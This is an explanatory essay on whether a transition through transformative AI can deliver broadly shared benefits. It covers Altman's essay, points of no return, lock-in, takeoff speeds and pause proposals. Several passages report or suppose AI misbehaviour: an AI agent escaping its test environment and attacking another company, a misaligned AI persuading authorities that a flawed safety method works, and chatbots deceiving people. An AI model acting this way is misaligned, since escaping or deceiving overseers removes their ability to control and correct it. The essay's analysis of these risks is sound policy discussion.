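# Whether a transition through transformative AI can be steered to broadly shared benefits

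## The claim that superintelligence will arrive gently and be widely shared

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists often use the term more narrowly, for machines that can do nearly all paid work. Several companies are trying to build such machines, and some of the people who run them expect to go further, to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They expect the transition to be smooth enough to manage and say its gains can reach everyone. Critics expect that the machines' owners will gain vast wealth while everyone else gets little, that a few people will hold political power, or that no one will control the AI systems.

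Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave the optimistic view its clearest statement in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), a short essay that he put on his blog on 10 June of that year. He writes for general readers and argues loosely, so the essay needs some taking apart. It contains five main claims:

1. The takeoff has started, and humanity is "past the event horizon". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from behind which nothing returns.
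2. Progress is "one smooth curve", and living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".
3. People can adapt to almost anything, including the loss of whole classes of jobs.
4. The world will grow rich so quickly that societies can seriously consider policies that were out of reach before.
5. The best path is to solve the alignment problem first (roughly, to get AI systems to pursue what people intend) and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

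For the first claim, Altman relies on feedback loops. Researchers already use AI to speed up AI research. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI. Later, robots that can mine, drive and run factories may build more robots and chip plants. He adds that the least likely part of the work, reaching the scientific insights behind OpenAI's models of the time, is already done.

The second claim rests on the fact that exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve. A quantity that doubles every year will be 32 times its present size in five years and was one thirty-second of its present size five years ago, and both statements will still be true a decade from now. This is what Altman means when he writes that the curve looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. Growth can be smooth in this sense and still be fast, since a quantity that doubles every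 month follows the same curve on a shorter time scale. Altman allows that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month.

Altman cites history as evidence that people will adapt. After the industrial revolution, they found new jobs and new things to want. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs fake, and Altman hopes that jobs a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people who do them. He also thinks people will keep one advantage over machines, which is that humans care about other humans and not very much about machines. He says little about policy. He expects the social contract to change in small steps that add up over decades, and he leaves open which measures the new wealth should pay for (public wealth funds are one candidate).

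In the economic part of the fifth claim, Altman argues that the price of intelligence should fall to near the price of the electricity it uses once machines build the data centres. He puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand queries costs about five cents. But that figure is for chat queries in 2025, and an AI system that works on a problem for hours uses far more electricity.

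Altman hedges more than his title suggests. He says that the path he lays out "might be something like" the right one, that abundance depends on good governance, and that some things "will go really wrong". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thinks things will not turn out fine by default.

### The terms of the dispute

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as any intellect that is far better than the most capable people at almost everything, from science to social skills and sound judgement. A chess computer does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. A corporation can do things that no single person can, but it does not qualify either because it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect.

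Bostrom thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and he called the possibility of such a sudden arrival the singularity hypothesis. In that sense, a gentle singularity is close to a contradiction. According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Altman said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", but he means a gradual process. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the word has no agreed threshold. People who argue over whether the singularity has come are sometimes arguing about different things.

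Recursive self-improvement would drive a takeoff, whether fast or slow. AI would do the research that produces better AI, which would then do that research better. Altman calls the present situation a "larval version" of this process. People use AI tools to find the insights that lead to better tools, but no system rewrites itself entirely on its own.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, its users or society intend, and those intentions can differ. Altman asks for a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively and "really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling and so serves a short-term preference at the expense of a long-term one. A weaker standard, obedience to whoever built the system, would be easier to define but would not settle whether the benefits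 are shared. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might give a superintelligence the goal of serving only its creators or those who commissioned it, and engineers could count that as successful alignment.

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive as wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets such as buildings, machines and company stock. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. If national income is 100 and wages are 60, the labour share is 60 per cent. If AI then triples income to 300 and wages rise to 90, workers earn 50 per cent more, but the labour share drops to 30 per cent. Whether such an outcome counts as broadly shared depends partly on values.

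The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A simple case connects it to the capital share. Suppose that everyone earns the same wage, that a fraction *p* of the population owns all the capital in equal stakes, and that the capital share is *s*. The owners then receive *s* + *p*(1 − *s*) of all income: the whole capital share plus their portion of the wages. With two groups, each of them equal inside, the Gini coefficient is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population, which here works out as

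G = *s*(1 − *p*).

If a tenth of the people own the capital (*p* = 0.1) and the capital share is 40 per cent, G is 0.36. If AI pushes the capital share to 80 per cent and ownership doesn't change, G doubles to 0.72. But if everyone holds an equal stake, *p* is 1 and G is zero, however little of the income goes to wages. Real economies are more complicated, not least because wages are also unequal. Still, the formula shows why the argument about sharing concerns both what happens to wages and who owns the capital.

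### Speed and sharing are separate questions

Altman's five claims do not guarantee that a smooth transition will lead to widely shared benefits. A country can become able to afford a policy and never adopt it, and people can adapt to a world in which most of them are relatively poor, as they have through most of history. The table shows how the speed of the transition and the spread of its gains can combine.

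| | Gains reach nearly everyone | Gains stay with a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual transition** | AI improves year by year and its price falls towards that of electricity. People change jobs, and governments add new forms of income support as tax revenue grows. This is Altman's scenario. | AI improves just as steadily. Each year a few more occupations pay less, and no single year is alarming enough to force a change in the law. After twenty years the owners of chips, land and data centres receive most of the income. |
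| **Abrupt transition** | One project goes from human-level AI to superintelligence within days. Its designers have given the system the goal of helping all people, and everyone receives a share. This is the outcome Bostrom hoped for. | One project gets there within days, and its system serves only the people who built it or paid for it. No rival is able to catch up. |

In all four cells of the table, the system serves at least some people. Bostrom also described a case outside the table, in which well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the wrong goal and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories, leaving no gains to divide.

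Speed and sharing are logically separate, but the speed of the transition can still affect how widely the benefits are shared. A slow transition gives legislatures time to act and competitors time to catch up, while a fast one favours whoever is ahead. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a related point about Bostrom's later proposals. He argued that a highly secretive international project makes sense if the last step is quick, but much less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". So the right way to secure a broad distribution may well depend on how fast AI develops.

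### Where the aim of sharing came from

Bostrom argued in 2003, before OpenAI existed, that at least all humans should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He reasoned that if the benefits are enormous, even a tiny share guarantees a very long and very good life, so including everybody matters more than exactly how the benefits are divided. In his 2014 book, he turned this into the common good principle, under which superintelligence should be built only to benefit humanity as a whole, and its builders should follow ethical ideals that most people hold. He thought agreement might be easier to reach than it looks, because extra wealth is worth less to people who already have a lot. He wanted people to agree early, while nobody yet knows who will come out ahead.

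Three years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) adopted Bostrom's principle almost word for word as principle 23, adding that the benefit should not go to "one state or organization". The document grew out of a conference that year, and some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed it. Under principle 14, AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and principle 15 extends this aim to the economic prosperity that AI creates. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), the psychologist Joshua Greene explains that some company or nation will get the technology first, and that declaring the principle in advance is a way to tell that party "It's not yours" before then.

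Others Conn interviewed were less comfortable with the wording. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted it to be explicit that people should benefit regardless of what they can afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that "as many people as possible" invites adding up gains and losses, so that benefits to many people could excuse serious harm to a few.

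OpenAI made the aim a corporate promise in its charter, which *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates to 2018. The charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI pledged to use any influence over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

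The company's leaders have restated the aim twice in 2026, with more attention to economics. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and that governments may need "new economic models" if everyone is to take part in the value it creates. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they want to give every person on Earth a personal AGI and the opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity. These are separate promises, because a person could have a superb free AI assistant and still have no income.

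### The position in December 2026

Altman predicted in the essay that 2026 would likely bring systems able to work out novel insights, and it did. In November an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that result alongside a spate of computer break-ins in which attackers used AI or probably did. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after one of its AI agents escaped from the closed environment it was being trained in. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. AI now does part of the work of AI research, and Altman and Pachocki think it may do a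 significant fraction of OpenAI's by March 2028. The company still treats superintelligence as yet to come.

These events have changed what the optimists ask for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he also writes that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and he wants developers to slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore.

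Altman has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, and published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A week later Sanders reported Altman saying that his confidence in switching on full recursive self-improvement with nothing going wrong for people is "not super-high". In June 2025 Altman expected a smooth transition and asked for alignment and wide access. By December 2026 he still wanted both, but he also thought the pace of the transition should be limited.

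## What a point of no return is and whether one has been passed

When Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", he did not say what had become irreversible. He could have meant that nobody can stop the technology any more, that AI progress has begun to drive further AI progress, or that people have lost most of their influence over how the transition turns out. The strongest claim he could have meant is lock-in, where some state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, has become stable for a very long time.

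Any one of these claims can be true while some of the others are false. For example, the chain reaction in a nuclear power station sustains itself, but the operators can still shut it down. Nobody could now rid the world of computers, but governments and companies have a lot of influence over what computers do. The table gives a test for each claim.

| Claim | What would show that it is true |
|---|---|
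| Nobody can stop AI development | The governments that host the big data centres and the chip industry try together to halt it, and it carries on. Short of that, the hardware for training a leading model becomes so cheap and common that inspectors could not find it. |
| AI progress feeds on itself | Progress keeps speeding up even though the number of human researchers and the spending on computers stay the same. |
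| People have lost most of their influence | The best available plan would barely change the odds of a bad outcome, whereas a few years earlier it would have changed them a lot. |
| A state of the world has locked in | A very well-informed observer could predict some important feature of society thousands of years ahead, and could not have done so before. |

### The feedback loop and Altman's singularity

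Altman's evidence concerns feedback loops, so it bears mainly on whether AI progress feeds on itself. It does in the weak sense that one improvement can help produce others. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce *r* further improvements of the same size, each of those produces *r* more, and so on. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. The loop doubles the effect of the original improvement if *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *r* is 0.9, but in both cases it dies out. The process keeps going by itself only if *r* reaches 1, and then only until it runs short of something else, such as chips or electricity.

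Altman's description of a larval version of recursive self-improvement gives a reason to think that *r* is above zero. A runaway process needs *r* to be at least 1, and his essay doesn't estimate it. The US government may start to collect relevant data. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill announced by Congressman Whitesides's office, would have the federal standards agency NIST track how much AI systems help to build the next generation of AI.

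Altman went further in July 2026, when he said on the *Relentless* podcast that we are in the singularity. Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a sceptic, Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson agreed that an escape and a loss of control would be part of a singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

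Altman and Jackson disagree partly because they apply different standards. Altman has in mind a long transition in which people stay in charge and daily life looks normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that on this view every new capability can count as another sign that the singularity has arrived, which makes the claim very hard to test. Jackson's standard is easier to test but probably too demanding, because the outcomes people fear could happen without meeting it. For example, a small group with obedient AI systems could shut everyone else out of the important decisions even if no machine had a goal of its own.

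### Whether anyone could stop AI development

The case that nobody can halt AI rests mostly on money and rivalry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI buildout is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of US wealth depends on the same shares. A government that halted AI would therefore reduce the savings of many voters.

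Rivalry may be the harder problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be safer if all slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose that a country gains an advantage worth 10 by racing while its rival holds back, and that racing raises the chance of a catastrophe in which the country would lose 1,000. If racing adds half a percentage point to that chance, the expected loss is 5, and the country does better to race. If it adds two points, the expected loss is 20, and the country does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. It may still race if it expects its rival to, because much of the danger would then exist anyway and holding back would only mean losing the race. Game theorists call this second case an assurance game. Each side would slow down if it could check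 that the other had, so inspection can solve the problem, which it can't do in a true prisoner's dilemma.

President Trump talks as though superintelligence offers a large prize and little danger. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the US to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Amodei opposes a pause by the US alone. On 6 December 2026, he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

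Open-weight models are a further obstacle, since anyone can download them and run them without the developer's permission. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up with the leading American models. Nobody can recall the copies already on people's machines, so in one respect the technology can no longer be stopped. But running an existing model takes far less hardware than training a better one, and a halt on new training would still hold the most advanced models at roughly their current level.

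Training frontier AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and their supply chain is narrow. For years the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest features on chips, and TSMC of Taiwan has made most of the most advanced ones. A few governments acting together could cut off the supply. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes a bill that would restrict another physical input by stopping new AI data centres in the US until there are safeguards, including one to make sure that workers share in the economic gains. Such controls weaken if researchers find ways to train equally good models on fewer chips, and they do little about chips that companies already have.

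Governments and companies have also halted particular systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI paused its own training after the July incident. All of these halts were short, and none covered the whole industry.

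Whole countries have sometimes held back from using a technology. Japan almost completely suppressed firearms during its long isolation, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The ban worked only while no well-armed outsider threatened the country, so the example supports the case for a global agreement more than the case for one country stopping alone. Many countries ban the cloning of human beings, and nobody is known to have done it. But cloning people brings little profit and no military advantage, so that ban was much easier to keep.

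### Proposals to stop or slow it

The best-known call to stop is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 prominent signatories that day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. The statement allows for superintelligence eventually, since it calls for a prohibition on development only until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

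The AI companies came closer to this position in 2026. In June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Anthropic proposed a coordinated temporary pause, or at least a slowdown. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, which don't exist yet, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutual pacing framework immediately.

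Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence. The bill would permanently prohibit developing or deploying it and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also commit the US to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, partly through export controls.

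*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts as superintelligence any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is a much lower bar than Bostrom's, which requires AI to vastly outperform the best humans in practically every field. A ban on AI that matches people would cover machines able to do nearly all paid work, which are supposed to produce most of the wealth that Altman hopes to share. Casar still expects medical breakthroughs from the AI that would remain legal.

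The ban would also cover systems with "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports would include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Chatbots can already deceive people, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how the new department measured these traits. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on far milder rules. Some critics object that the US should not stop without an international agreement. Casar answers that no other industry gets to set limits according to its own tolerance for risk, which is a fair complaint about self-regulation but does not address the worry that China would continue.

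By the test in the table, nobody has shown that AI is unstoppable, because the governments that could stop it have never tried together. They may never agree to try, but that would be a political failure, which is easier to reverse than a complete loss of control over the technology.

### Kokotajlo's point of no return

If people could stop AI but will not, they might still be able to make it safer, or they might already have lost that chance. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes the point of no return as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". He speaks of a day only for convenience, and expects people to lose influence gradually over an extended period. The point of no return could come when a dangerous system goes into use, when it finishes training, or years before that if weaker AI systems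 have already set events on a bad course.

Kokotajlo was arguing against people who treat economic growth as the alarm bell. They expected the world economy to grow noticeably faster before AI became powerful enough to be a serious danger. He replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Faster growth would be an effect of new AI capabilities, and it would come some time after them.
2. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities, and it would also come some time after them.
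3. There is no good reason to think that the two sets of capabilities arrive together or that the two delays are equally long.
4. So the point of no return could come years before growth speeds up, or years after.

Suppose AI good enough to run factories arrives in 2030 and takes eight years to spread widely enough to show in the growth figures. AI good enough to outmanoeuvre a government arrives in 2034 and takes one year to do it. The point of no return is then 2035, three years before the economy takes off, so the takeoff comes too late to serve as a warning.

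The conclusion that this could happen is modest and hard to dispute. Kokotajlo also thinks it probably will happen, based on a list of scenarios. Several depend on the difference between transforming an economy and taking power. To accelerate the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A war or a political campaign can be over much sooner (Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico). AI also has to be cheaper than human workers before it replaces them on a large scale, but a political faction could afford a single very clever system that costs a million dollars a day.

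An AI system with bad aims might not need to seize power if it could neutralise the people who would otherwise stop it, for instance by helping to persuade the authorities that a defective safety method had worked. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, so the system would only have to support them. Humans who dismiss the risks could use obedient AI to win the argument in the same way. AI-powered persuasion could also damage public debate so badly that societies can no longer work out what to do.

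The remaining scenarios are more varied. AI might jump quickly from being useless at important tasks to being good at all of them. Rival superpowers might hoard their best systems and never sell them, so that growth stays low. Someone might use the new tools to cause a global catastrophe, which could be easier than speeding up the economy. Or research might move so fast that a dangerous invention arrives before companies have put earlier useful ones to work. Kokotajlo adds unknown possibilities to the list and argues that with so many routes, at least one is fairly likely to come first. This follows only if the routes are reasonably plausible and don't all depend on the same assumption. Most of them do assume that people put new technology to productive use more slowly than someone can use it to gain power.

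Kokotajlo offers a historical parallel, though he warns against relying on it too heavily. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly its old trend, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. For the peoples under European rule, the point of no return had come well before the boom. In a comment below the post, Matthew Barnett added economic evidence, quoting Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who find that a major new technology may at first lower output and employment while firms reorganise around it.

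Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the shared assumption. According to a later note by Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first because AI would shorten product development. Companies could then put each generation of AI to work in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Christiano also gave rough odds for several of the scenarios, which he said he had made up on the spot: about 25 per cent for a fast takeoff, 10 per cent for AI being ready for politics or war before it is ready for the wider economy, and 5 per cent for hoarding.

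Christiano also objects that the concept doesn't specify who could still turn back. If we ask what people would actually have done, the outcome may have been inevitable long before anyone built AI. If we instead assume unprecedented political will, he thinks it would most likely not be too late until the economy was more than doubling every year. The date therefore depends on whom we have in mind and what we assume they are willing to do.

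"Pacing the Frontier", which AI company employees signed, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. As of 2026, a single company may already have passed something like a point of no return, since its own restraint would do little except give someone else the lead. The American and Chinese governments acting together probably have not, because they could still order inspections, restrict chips or halt the largest training runs, all of which would plausibly change the odds.

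There are two reasons to be cautious about that judgement. First, Kokotajlo concedes that the market value of AI companies would be a much better warning sign than world output, and by the summer of 2026 that sign was very visible. However, market value measures what investors expect to earn, and is a poor guide to how much control people have left. Second, people could pass a point of no return without noticing, just as an astronaut would notice nothing special when crossing the event horizon of a large enough black hole. In the scenario where officials accept a defective safety method, the public would see a reassuring announcement and carry on as before.

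### How a state of the world could become permanent

A group that loses its influence may regain it, as many colonised peoples did. Lock-in would prevent that for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how advanced AI could make lock-in possible. They assume AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

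Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as the moment when key aspects of a civilisation become almost impossible to change. They avoid his wording because it requires specifying who might make the change, which is essentially Christiano's complaint about the point of no return. They acknowledge that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current opinions for ever from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

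The argument starts with preserving information. Founders of past institutions left written texts, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a modern dilemma. An AI system could store an entire mind that understands what the founders wanted and can judge new cases. Keeping several copies would protect that mind against damage. If each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in some period, and the copies fail independently, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong result about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies the figure is about 0.001 per cent. A meteorite would destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep them far apart.

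A perfect record of the institution's values is of little use if the officials who carry them out have other goals. Human officials always do, so the institution would replace them with AI systems that it has aligned with its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think aligning these systems is easier than the usual alignment problem, because the systems need only human-level ability and a dominant institution has no competitors, so it can use slow and expensive methods. But even well-aligned systems might change their values as they learn about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often to an earlier tested state, have less experienced copies check the work of more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote among many copies. An institution that feared such changes above all else could forbid philosophical inquiry or stop technical progress altogether.

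The last step is to prevent disruption from outside, and here the argument assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. Natural disasters would pose little threat to it, because AI systems do not catch human diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun. The institution would keep human opponents under surveillance. *AGI and Lock-in* uses estimates that renting enough chips to match or exceed the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, using that much computing power to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and even the slower rate would cut the annual cost to about $2,400 after twenty years. The institution would probably need far less surveillance than this.

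Past regimes were vulnerable in ways that a world government relying on AI need not be. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies ended it. Other regimes have fallen to coups by their own soldiers, or have changed course when a leader died. Aligned AI soldiers would not mutiny, AI systems need not age, and a world government would have no foreign enemies unless it encountered an alien civilization.

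Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss whether this is feasible but say little about how likely it is, and they allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could not later change. They consider the parts of their argument about information and disruption solid, but are less sure of the part about values because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, where it could let everything stagnate.

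Nobody knows how to align AI this reliably, but that objection offers little comfort, since they expect that a world full of powerful unaligned AI would more likely end up under the machines' control than go on as before. The assumption of uncontested dominance seems to me weaker than the assumption of reliable alignment, and they themselves regard agreement between rival powers as a bigger obstacle than cost.

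The United States and China have not managed to agree even on a pause. The three also accept that a philosophical objection may be correct. If careful moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could lock in anything else.

There is a simple argument that lock-in is likely in the long run. If the chance of entering a permanent state is 0.1 per cent each year, a society has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it for five thousand. The conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying above some minimum. A society could push that chance towards zero, but only by making its own openness very stable.

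Some kinds of lock-in could be good. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions locking in basic human rights, and institutions that resist all change except through approved processes such as voting and moral reflection. A lasting guarantee that everyone receives a share of the wealth from AI could be another example. It would protect people who had lost their bargaining power as workers if a later government or company wanted to keep all of that wealth. But a badly written guarantee would be hard to fix. For example, one that covered only citizens alive at signing would exclude everyone born later.

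Nothing of this kind had locked in by December 2026. No government or company had uncontested power over the rest of the world, and the race between the United States and China is evidence of that.

### Whether talk of thresholds discourages action

People who believe it is too late have little reason to try. The effect is worse in an assurance game, because each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. When a prominent person declares that nobody can stop AI, that expectation falls on both sides, which can help make the claim true. The declaration could also help bring about Kokotajlo's scenario of neutralised opposition without any AI system having to persuade anyone.

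Pessimism alone is a poor reason to give up, though. If a campaign for a treaty costs 1 and the treaty would be worth 1,000, the campaign is worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a thousand. Amodei's remark about China follows this logic. Doing nothing would make sense only if the chance were practically zero, and the evidence for a feedback loop doesn't show that it is.

Altman's conduct suggests that talk of a threshold need not lead to resignation. Within days of saying that we are in the singularity, he told reporters in Washington that he had discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". Warnings about a threshold that still lies ahead may even push people to act. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that companies and governments must lay the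 groundwork for cooperation in advance or it will be too late. Readers who are told that the threshold has already been passed get no such deadline, and they may conclude that they cannot influence how the gains are divided either. However, no feedback loop in AI research determines who owns the machines or who pays tax on them.

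## Whether steady technical progress makes a manageable transition

Altman says that AI progress follows one smooth curve and that living through it will probably feel manageable. A smooth curve means that AI passes through every stage without skipping any. Whether the transition feels manageable depends much more on how quickly each stage follows the last and how long institutions take to react.

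Steady technical progress does not guarantee a manageable transition. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years to go from a proposal, in April 2021, to a law in force, in August 2024. For a rough calculation, suppose a legislature needs three years to deal with any new problem. By the time the law takes effect, a problem that doubles in size every year will have grown eightfold, one that doubles every six months 64-fold, and one that doubles every three months about 4,000-fold, even though all three grow smoothly. People can manage the change if they react quickly compared with the doubling time, or if they prepared their response in advance.

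### What counts as a slow takeoff

Bostrom's 2014 book classifies takeoffs by how long they last. As the research group AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano instead defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output normally grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 or 24 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be by far the fastest boom the world economy has ever had.

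Christiano reasons that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build slightly worse AI that already has huge effects. A slow takeoff therefore means larger effects sooner. For example, if superintelligence arrives in 2035 either way, a fast takeoff might leave economic growth at 3 per cent until 2034 and then change everything at once, while in a slow one weaker AI might already have pushed growth to 20 per cent by 2031 and upset jobs, politics and armies. A slow takeoff might even make superintelligence arrive earlier. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones speed it up many times over, so the last stages take much less time than naively expected.

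The weak step in Christiano's argument is the assumption that slightly worse AI is almost as useful. A technology can be nearly complete and still be useless, like a bridge that reaches 95 per cent of the way across a river. If some last ingredient turns a set of limited tools into a general researcher, AI may improve for years before then with little visible effect.

Total output can also accelerate sharply when AI's own output grows at a constant rate. A worked example in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers and assumes its output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 and AI output starts at 1/81, total output grows by about 2 per cent in the first year, 7 in the second, 20 in the third, 50 in the fourth and 100 in the fifth. In the four years before that one-year doubling, total output rises from 1.01 to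 2, just short of the four-year doubling that Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires. If human output grew by 1 per cent a year, the example would pass the test, though people living through the two versions would hardly notice the difference.

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson guesses that full automation requires about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as 20 per cent automation, where effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the quality of the software. If human investment alone raised it about threefold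 a year, takeoff would take eight years. A more careful model of human investment gives about 12 years, and letting AI take over part of the research and the wider economy cuts this to about five. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, and 80 per cent of the results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

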